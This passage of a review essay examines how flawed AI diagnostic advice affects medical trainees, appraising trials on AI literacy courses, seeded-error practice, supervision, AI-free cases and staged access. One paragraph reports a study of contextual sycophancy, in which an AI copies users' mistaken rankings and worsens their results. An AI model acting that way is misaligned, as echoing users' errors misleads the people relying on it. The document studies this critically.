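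To measure the effect of training, researchers would need two more groups of untrained physicians, one given error-free advice and the other flawed advice. They could then compare the drop caused by flawed advice in untrained physicians with the drop in trained ones. This would take a large trial. With 22 physicians in each group, the margin of error on a single drop was 5.7 points, and on the difference between two such drops it would be about 8 (5.7 × √2). If training reduced the drop by 8 points, a trial with groups of this size would detect the effect only about half the time.

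### Is the problem AI or any wrong information?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the drop resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source, and that being equally suspicious of all AI output is the wrong response to AI errors.

The trial's design leaves room for their interpretation. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also do worse, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague. No group worked without AI either, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. The physicians' unaided score probably lay between the two groups' scores.

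If flawed AI advice misleads doctors in the same way as flawed advice from a colleague, a course about language models may be teaching the wrong subject. Doctors would need practice in reconsidering any suggested diagnosis, whatever its source. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same flawed text, labelled "GPT-4o" for one group and "a colleague" for the other, and giving a third group no advice.

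The finding matters even if AI errors affect doctors exactly as a colleague's errors would, because a trainee can consult a chatbot about every patient, whereas a referral letter with a wrong diagnosis arrives only occasionally. A trainee can also ask a colleague how sure they are, and may know from experience how far to trust them. Qazi and colleagues call for safeguards that ensure human oversight. This does not require treating every recommendation with suspicion, so the two sides disagree more about the cause than about the remedy.

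Experiments outside medicine support the objection to uniform suspicion. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes a 2025 study by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. The AI's advice got worse during the experiment. Telling participants to question every piece of advice hardly changed how they used it and tended to worsen their performance. Participants noticed the decline and trusted the AI less, but their trust did not fully recover when its advice improved. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, a summary of an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, also reports that generic warnings do not prevent automation bias.

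### A lecture followed by a case

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried out a teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical training. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them.

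After using the AI, 65 students (35%) ranked the diagnoses more accurately, 26 (14%) ranked them less accurately and 94 showed no change. The students who scored lowest beforehand improved most. Some improvement might have occurred without AI, because all the students had a second chance to think about the case. Low scorers also had the most room to improve, and some had probably been unlucky the first time. The study had no control group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so it can't separate these effects from the AI's.

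The study also can't show what effect the lecture had, because every student attended it. The 26 students got worse despite having just heard about AI's limitations, but without the lecture that number might have been higher or the same.

Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students were asked how much the AI had influenced them. A student whose list got worse and who answered "a lot" gave an accurate answer. Asking students whether the AI had made their list better or worse would have tested the conclusion directly.

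The exercise gives teachers something concrete to discuss. Hayden and colleagues recommend a faculty-led debriefing, where a student whose ranking got worse could identify the sentence that persuaded them and the case finding that should have made them doubt it.

### Courses that measured reliance on wrong answers

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and fails, and the ability to use it well. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short AI literacy lesson with 36 final-year secondary school students in Estonia. The researchers randomly assigned 19 of them to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with examples of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles and were given ChatGPT's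 recommendations, which were wrong for four of the puzzles.

| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations accepted** | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| **Right recommendations rejected** | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The text significantly increased underreliance but did not significantly reduce overreliance. The sample of students was too small to rule out a useful reduction. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

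Rejecting a wrong recommendation also did not usually lead students to the right answer. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times and then answered correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Most of these students suspected the advice, or preferred to work alone, but could not solve the puzzle.

These figures give a rough estimate of how the text affected accuracy. On puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong, rejecting 7.2% more of its recommendations would produce about 2.3% more right answers (7.2 × 0.32). On puzzles where it was right, rejecting 17.7% more would produce 17.7% fewer right answers. At those rates, reading the text would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than about 12% of the time (2.3 / 20).

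The true threshold is probably higher, because the experiment exaggerated the harm of rejecting good advice. When a student declined a recommendation, the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, so a student who wanted to solve a puzzle unaided could not choose the right answer if ChatGPT had given it.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning reduced overreliance. Chiang and Yin told readers that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which gave readers a reason to doubt some answers more than others. This may be why their warning worked when a general call for scepticism did not. The studies used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

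A longer course gave somewhat better results with younger pupils. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 as they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

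Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

The workshop did not make pupils suspicious of everything, since both groups accepted the complete prompts at similar rates. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by the school timetable and excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or motivation from the start.

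For trainees, the most relevant skill here is noticing when a chatbot lacks information. A student who types "chest pain with ST elevation" has also written an incomplete prompt, and the habit of asking a follow-up question might reveal that leaning forward eases the pain. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. The poor answers in the experiment resulted from information missing from the prompt, so the results don't show how pupils would respond to a plausible error in the answer to a complete question.

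Lessons in prompting can also change the advice people receive. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied people ranking items with an AI's help. When the AI adopted users' mistakes, both its advice and the users' final results got worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking directly, but users' errors still appeared in its answers. The researchers conclude that teaching may not be enough and that the systems need to change. Lopez's results also suggest this, since a standing warning that the user was inexperienced removed much of the harm in some models and required no skill from the user.

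### Courses that measured confidence

Some evaluations measure how learners feel about their skills but don't test whether they can find an error. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents replaced a journal club, a meeting where doctors discuss research papers. The residents prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared its outputs in small groups and learned a framework for appraising them.

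Of the 72 eligible residents, 53 completed a survey beforehand and 44 afterwards. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The researchers could not match each resident's two anonymous surveys, so part of the change may reflect who chose to reply. Greater confidence may also leave residents worse off if they do not find more errors.

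The French pupils' self-ratings on a questionnaire about generative AI had almost no correlation with their results on the science problems (r = 0.01), although the questionnaire had not been validated for their age. In Estonia, students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, yet they rejected more of its correct answers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it the most. Xin's survey of students who used AI under supervision, discussed in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, also relied on self-reports of AI literacy and critical thinking.

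One result that Puppart and Aru cite is more favourable to self-reports. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who called themselves "extremely familiar". This is a correlation, and clinicians who know about machine learning may differ in other ways. The result also covers agreement with the AI in general, so the unfamiliar clinicians may sometimes have been right to agree.

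### Practice with seeded errors and feedback

Trainees can practise finding errors in AI explanations if the teacher already knows where the errors are. The teacher prepares a set of cases with explanations, some sound and some containing a deliberate error. Trainees accept or reject each explanation and name the finding that decided it. The teacher immediately gives the answer and points out the clue. On a ward, trainees may wait weeks to learn that an explanation was wrong, or never find out.

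The Imperial College session came close to this format, though it used GPT-3.5's own mistakes instead of seeded ones. During a revision lecture, students judged ten GPT-3.5 answers to exam questions, five of which were wrong, and received immediate feedback. On the median question, 61% judged the answer correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This fell to 56% when the researchers excluded students who gave vague or inaccurate reasons.

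On average across the ten questions, 71% of students recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognised a right answer as right, a difference that the median does not show. The students knew they were looking for mistakes, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

That level of suspicion would be hard to sustain with a better tool. Given 100 answers from an AI that was right 90% of the time, these students would reject about seven of the ten wrong answers and 39 of the 90 right ones. Only about 15% of the rejected answers would be wrong. A resident who called a supervisor about each rejected answer would be asking about nearly half of the AI's output.

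The session can't show whether feedback taught students to spot errors, because it had no control group or later test. The response rate fell from 98% to 59% as the questions went on, and accuracy was generally lower on questions that fewer students answered. The feedback may still have worked, since the questions covered different subjects and the students who stopped responding may have differed from the rest.

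Feedback also does not always teach people when to trust an aid. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which participants used a simpler automated aid and learned immediately how well they had done. Trust in the aid fell in both groups and did not follow changes in its reliability. Telling trainees only whether they were right or wrong may therefore be less useful than showing them what they missed.

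A convincing test of seeded-error practice would randomly assign trainees to practise on the same cases with or without feedback. Some weeks later, all of them would judge a mix of right and wrong explanations of new cases, without being told how many errors to expect. Researchers would count the errors trainees caught and the sound explanations they rejected. Cases on familiar diseases would show whether trainees had learned more medicine, and cases on unfamiliar diseases whether they had learned a skill that transfers.

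Teachers can already design the exercise to reward trainees for accepting sound AI explanations as well as for rejecting misleading ones. ICT&health's *Experts warn* reports a proposal to grade trainees' reasoning process as well as their final answers, which would stop a student from scoring well by rejecting everything. The exercise also needs a mix of errors, because a set containing only false facts would train students to look things up, which would not help them with an explanation that omits a finding.

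In the chest-pain case, the feedback would point to the patient's leaning forward and the widespread ST elevation. The next case could be a man whose ST elevation appears only in the leads facing one wall of the heart, and whose pain stays the same in any position. The chatbot would again answer "heart attack" for much the same reason, and this time the student should accept the answer.

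## Supervision and limits on access during training

Practice with deliberately planted errors works because the teacher already knows the diagnosis. On a ward, perhaps nobody knows it yet, and a trainee who misses the flaw in an AI explanation will act on that explanation unless someone else steps in. A teaching hospital can have senior doctors review AI-assisted work, set aside cases for trainees to do without AI, give trainees more access to AI as they show skill, and log the tool's errors.

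Supervision and limits on access address two harms. The first is a wrong decision, such as sending a man with pericarditis for an invasive heart procedure he doesn't need. The second is a wrong lesson, such as when a student learns that ST elevation means a heart attack and later repeats the mistake without the chatbot. A senior doctor who changes the diagnosis to pericarditis prevents the first harm, but the second remains unless the student also learns why the chatbot's reason was not enough. When the AI's diagnosis is right but its reason is false, a supervisor who reviews only decisions will find nothing to correct.

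### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Never-skilling is when a trainee fails to develop a skill, while mis-skilling is when a trainee learns an AI's error and uses it as knowledge. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms alongside deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had, and adds that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. Researchers have reported deskilling in experienced endoscopists.

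*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees. The nearest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which school students who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it, and a study in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI understood it less well afterwards.

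Some never-skilling may be harmless. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do the same operations without it, and Tsim and colleagues repeat the argument that these surgeons don't need to. Diagnosis is a harder case, because a doctor who can't diagnose unaided can't check the AI's diagnosis.

Tsim and colleagues go too far in counting Teng's trial as direct evidence of mis-skilling. Teng's students chose wrong answers after reading misleading explanations, but nobody tested them later without the explanations, so the trial didn't measure whether they had retained the errors. A more telling sign of mis-skilling, listed in *AI In Dental Education*, is that a learner keeps reproducing the AI's errors when reasoning independently. Researchers could test for this by bringing students back some weeks later and giving them new cases in which the false rule leads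 to one particular wrong answer. If the misled students chose that answer more often than a control group, this would show that they had learned the error.

If mis-skilling occurs, it may be harder to fix than a gap in knowledge. Tsim and colleagues cite research on unlearning suggesting that people have to suppress a false idea before they can learn the correct one. A trainee may also notice a gap, but one who has learned a false rule will tend to think they already know the answer.

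### Review by a senior doctor

Review by a senior doctor mainly protects the patient. It works only if the AI has not already shaped the senior doctor's judgment, and ordinary ward routine makes that difficult. A student who has accepted a diagnosis of heart attack may describe the case to the senior doctor as selectively as to a chatbot. The senior doctor's judgment would be more independent if they saw the patient or read the record before hearing the AI's answer.

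Even then, seniority gives incomplete protection. The dental radiologists in Amsterdam found fewer lesions with AI than without it. Another weakness, according to *Deskilling dilemma*, is that trainees often know the technology better than their supervising faculty. A cardiologist who has never used the chatbot will recognise pericarditis but may not know that the chatbot could have given its answer because the student typed a guess into the prompt.

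Review on request is weaker than routine review, because a trainee who feels sure of a wrong explanation may not ask for it.

To protect the trainee's learning as well, the senior doctor has to examine the reasoning. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the thinking behind it. They propose two lines of questioning:

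- The supervisor asks why the trainee thought it appropriate to use AI for this task, given what the trainee already knows.
- The supervisor asks the trainee to reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI's output, say how it could be wrong, and fit it to the rest of the patient's findings.

In the chest-pain case, the second line of questioning might start with "What else raises the ST segment?" A student who only read the chatbot's answer can't reply, so the supervisor finds the gap while the patient is still in the department. The supervisor could not have found it from the finished note, because a trainee who read the AI's text passively may submit the same words as one who checked it carefully.

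Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports on a similar framework, DEFT-AI, from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement.

Questioning trainees about their use of AI takes senior doctors' time. In an invented example, 20 trainees each consult an AI about ten cases a day, 5% of its explanations are wrong, and trainees accept 60% of the wrong ones, or six a day. If a senior doctor spends three extra minutes on each of the 200 cases and catches two thirds of the accepted errors, it takes ten hours to catch four errors. Few hospitals could therefore question every use of AI. Limiting the questions to decisions that are dangerous to get wrong, such as sending a patient with chest pain home, would reduce the time needed to protect today's patients. But it would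 leave many wrong lessons uncorrected, since a trainee can learn one just as easily from a minor case.

### A year of supervised rotations

The main study of students using AI under supervision, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is encouraging at first sight. It followed fourth- and fifth-year students from three Chinese universities through 12 months of hospital rotations. (This is the survey mentioned earlier as Xin's, the name used in the *npj Digital Medicine* editorial.) Of the 450 students enrolled, 372 completed all three questionnaires. The students used tools that mark findings on scans and software that suggests possible diagnoses from the patient's record, with senior doctors supervising.

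Students who reported using AI more actively at the start reported higher AI literacy six months later, and those with higher AI literacy reported better critical thinking at 12 months. A student one standard deviation higher on AI use at the start scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher on critical thinking a year later, or roughly 0.15 points on the seven-point scale.

For all three measures, students rated their own agreement with statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions", and nobody checked whether the ratings were accurate. Beginners are poor judges of their own performance. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

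The measures also overlap. The AI-use questionnaire asked how far students "critically evaluate AI diagnostic recommendations", so a student who considers themselves critical would score highly on both AI use and critical thinking. Yang and colleagues found that AI use and AI literacy were statistically distinct, but people who rate themselves generously tend to do so on every scale.

The larger problem is that every student had supervision. To detect an effect of supervision, Yang and colleagues needed to compare students who had it with students who did not, or students who had more of it with those who had less, and they did not measure the quality of the mentoring. The study also had no group without AI. Average critical thinking rose from 4.23 to 4.78 over the year, but a year on the wards might well do that by itself. The data therefore can't support the paper's claim that the benefits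 "likely depend" on supervision, though its caution against assuming them without supervision is sensible.

### Does supervision reconcile the two studies?

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares Yang's study, which associated AI with better thinking, with Teng's trial, which found that misleading explanations did serious harm and correct ones brought no benefit. It suggests that supervision is the most obvious way to reconcile the findings, because senior doctors supervised Yang's students and nobody supervised Teng's.

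That is possible, but the studies differ in almost every other way too. Yang's students were near the end of medical school, while Teng's had not started their main clinical rotations. Yang's students used working hospital tools for a year, while a third of Teng's read 25 deliberately misleading explanations in one test. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast. The results may not conflict, because a student can rate their own critical thinking higher every six months and still choose the wrong answer when a fluent explanation supports it. Yang and colleagues never tested their students on wrong AI output.

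The editorial itself expresses doubt that supervision is enough, but this doubt is based on a misreading. It presents 38% as the limit of what supervision contributed, when in the study 38% is the share of the link between AI use and critical thinking that runs through AI literacy. Even that share is doubtful, because the published total association is 0.237 and the part that bypasses AI literacy is 0.095, which leaves 60% for AI literacy. The editorial also describes the benefit as weaker in students who lacked "performance-oriented goals", meaning a wish to show that they are competent, but Yang and colleagues found it weaker in students who had them.

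The editorial's other suggestion, that students learn more by working actively through real cases than by reading finished answers in a test, is at least as plausible. Supervision and active work usually come together, since a supervisor's questions make the student think. Separating their effects would take a trial that randomly assigned students to discuss AI explanations with a senior doctor, work through them alone with the same questions in writing, or only read them. Some of the explanations would have to be wrong, and a later test without AI would measure what the students had retained.

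### Cases without AI

AI-free cases are meant to prevent never-skilling. The trainee has to collect the findings, think of possible diagnoses and choose between them, with help from a human supervisor. These cases also show how well the trainee works unaided, which AI-assisted work hides. They can also expose mis-skilling, because a trainee who reasons aloud without a chatbot may reveal a false rule learned from one.

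Setting practice cases without AI mostly takes up teaching time, but when the patients are real, the trainee also loses good advice. In the experiments by He and colleagues, novices working without AI were right about 68% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had it, so a hospital that sets AI-free cases needs a senior doctor close enough to catch the additional errors. AI-free work is as hard to enforce as withheld explanations, since students can still use AI on their phones.

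Opinions differ on how early trainees should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests that trainees should perhaps gain basic clinical competence before they have access to it. Tsim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to patients with chest pain. In their view, a second-year student on the first day of an emergency rotation should work out the possible diagnoses with a human expert and no AI, whereas a senior resident who has seen hundreds of these patients can use AI without much risk to their development.

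### Learning to read scans with AI

The experiments by He and colleagues are the best evidence against a strict rule of "no AI for beginners". The researchers recruited 576 medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital, all new to radiological diagnosis. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases and judged whether the nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous.

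In the first experiment, 336 trainees had AI only in the workshop, only during the 30 test cases, in both or in neither. In the workshop, the AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measured features such as volume and density. It classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly. The last two columns of the table combine the judgments of three trainees at a time by majority vote, and show how far the vote fell short of what it would have achieved if the trainees' errors had been independent.

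| AI in workshop | AI during test | Individual accuracy | Majority of three | Shortfall from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No** | No | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| **Yes** | No | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| **No** | Yes | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| **Yes** | Yes | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who had learned with AI did better without it afterwards, by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). The gain is small, but it suggests that training with AI does not always leave people less able to work alone.

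He and colleagues also conclude that training with AI makes people's errors more alike. Consistent with this, the shortfall in the table was 1.3 points larger after AI training than after ordinary training. But by another of their measures, errors were shared less widely after AI training than without AI. When a trainee in the group without any AI misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 members of the group misjudged it too. The average was 41 after AI training, partly because there were fewer errors to share, and 26 for trainees who had AI only during the test. AI training therefore made errors more alike compared with AI only during the test, but hardly, if at all, compared with no AI. The paper reports the 1.3-point difference as statistically significant, but that test compares thousands of random regroupings of the same people, which makes a small difference look more certain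 than it is.

If the effect is real, it makes informal second opinions less reliable. A junior doctor who asks a colleague trained on the same tool is more likely to hear the same mistake, and will take the agreement as confirmation.

The second experiment, with 240 new participants, gave a stronger result. One group had AI for the first 15 test scans but not for the last 15, on which they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had AI. Another group had a workshop in which the AI gave only the nodule's location and a probability, without the seven features, and scored 82.4%. Some benefit therefore came from seeing many scans with mostly accurate predictions, even with little explanation.

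These trainees always had the scan in front of them and had to make the final decision, and the best performers won a cash prize. He and colleagues warn that results may differ for tools that write out an answer the user can copy. A chatbot that lists the diagnoses and argues for one is much more like those tools, so the case for starting beginners without AI is stronger for chatbots than for software that marks scans.

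### Training on wrong AI output

Neither experiment trained anyone on deliberately incorrect AI output, so they provide little evidence about mis-skilling. In the first experiment, however, the AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Trainees who had AI during the test rejected those incorrect predictions about two thirds of the time, whether or not they had also trained with it. Training with AI did make them less likely to reject correct predictions (15.5%, compared with 22.8% without it).

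He and colleagues report that AI-trained participants overrode wrong predictions more often under a stricter definition, in which the AI counts as predicting cancer only when it gives a probability of at least 95%. This is poor evidence of resistance to misleading advice, because if a patient has cancer and the screen shows 80%, the definition records the AI as wrong and a trainee who answers "cancer" as having overruled it. The published statistics imply that the change raises the number of "wrong" predictions from five to 13.

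The proposed reason for the benefit is somewhat concerning. He and colleagues compare their novices to a program learning from labelled examples, and say such learning works when the labels are mostly right. A tool that was usually right but always called one kind of early cancer harmless could teach trainees to make the same mistake, even as their average accuracy rose. The results contain a faint hint of this. Trainees who learned with AI and then worked alone found 74.7% of the cancers, compared with 78.8% for those who had never had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody checked whether trainees who had seen a particular wrong prediction went on to misjudge similar scans.

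*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study with a safer arrangement, in which 24 trainees and junior radiologists learned to recognise cleft lip and palate on fetal ultrasound scans. Over four rounds, they studied 20 cases and then diagnosed 300 others without AI. Of those 300, 200 were the same each time and 100 were new. Everyone saw the correct diagnosis for each training case. Half also saw the AI's analysis, which included the name of the view, boxes around the lip, gum and palate, and a recommended diagnosis.

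On new cases, the more accurate of the two experience levels scored 97.1% after AI training and 95.8% after ordinary training, a statistically significant difference. The less accurate level scored 90.9% after AI training and 89.5% after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper labels the groups inconsistently, but the radiologists were presumably the more accurate. With six people in each group, a few quick learners could account for differences of this size.

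The pilot's design is more useful than its results. Participants saw the correct diagnosis beside the AI's analysis, so they could tell at once when the AI was wrong and were unlikely to learn something false from it. This resembles the earlier idea of delaying explanations until a biopsy or a senior doctor has settled the diagnosis. The pilot suggests that the arrangement does no harm and may help a little, but no group trained on the AI's output alone, so it can't show how much the correct diagnoses protected participants.

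### Widening access with demonstrated skill

Developments Today, a news site, describes a three-phase proposal for staged access to AI. Students first show that they can reason through problems alone, then learn when to trust AI and when to doubt it, and only then use it in clinical training under supervision. The first phase is meant to prevent never-skilling (failing to develop a skill in the first place), and the second to prevent overreliance.

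The results from the radiology residents described earlier give this some support, because those who had finished their breast-imaging rotation were much harder to mislead. But trainees who pass a test of unaided diagnosis may still be unsafe with AI. In Khanna's study, students with high accuracy but low confidence still became less accurate when given wrong explanations. A test for access should therefore include some cases with a misleading explanation.

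Tsim and colleagues object to fixed phases for a whole year group, because a student may be ready to use AI for chest pain but not for rashes. Setting access by task would fit trainees better, but it needs far more testing. Suppose a trainee must get 16 of 20 unaided cases right to unlock AI for a topic. A trainee with a true accuracy of 70% would still pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would fail about 17% of the time. Testing thirty topics would take 600 cases per trainee, and more for reliable results. A school could reduce the burden by grouping topics or by counting supervised cases that trainees see anyway.

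Letting trainees decide for themselves when to use AI would cost almost nothing, but it relies on self-assessment, which beginners do badly. Tsim and colleagues propose a scheme in which learners classify each task by how much AI help suits it. To allow for beginners' poor self-assessment, they want teachers to make or check the classifications at first, then gradually hand this over to learners. Nobody has tested the scheme yet.

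### Logging errors

An error that one supervisor catches can mislead another trainee the next day. A log of these errors lets a hospital warn other users, report the fault to the developer and turn the case into teaching material. It can also show which errors are typical of a tool, which short courses usually don't cover. If the log recorded which trainees had seen a false explanation, a teacher could correct what they had learned.

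An error log misses plausible errors that fooled both the trainee and the supervisor, so a short log can mean a good tool or poor checking. To estimate the true error rate, a hospital would have to review a random sample of AI-assisted cases after the final diagnosis is known. If reviewers found 20 wrong explanations in 400 cases, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. At five minutes a case, the review would take about 33 hours of expert time, and a new version of the model could make the result out of date.

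Tsim and colleagues suggest that trainees also keep a written log before, during and after using AI. Comparing the entries would show whether the AI changed the trainee's mind and why. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends following trainees' skills over the years to catch never-skilling and mis-skilling early. Either record could discourage honesty if it counts towards grades, because trainees who admit accepting a wrong explanation could be marked down.

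### What schools and hospitals have put in place

Institutions have mostly worked on policies and courses. Tsim and colleagues list four examples in the United States, all of which began before 2026:

- Quillen College of Medicine in Tennessee has a five-step process that links its AI policy to decisions about access.
- The Geisel School of Medicine at Dartmouth announced an AI curriculum that runs through all four years of training.
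- Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, has moved towards rules for the use of AI in clinical practice across its health system.
- The Association of American Medical Colleges published seven guiding principles and a checklist for schools writing their own policies.

In a 2026 survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 97.1% of doctors in postgraduate training reported no formal teaching about AI, but 85.5% already used it for clinical decisions, writing or research.

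Tsim and colleagues argue that rules for a whole school or hospital don't help when a student consults a chatbot about a particular patient. A supervisor can help, but only if they have time to ask how the student reached the diagnosis and know enough about the tool to follow the answer. Hospitals that want this supervision will have to train senior doctors as well as students, and give the senior doctors time to supervise.
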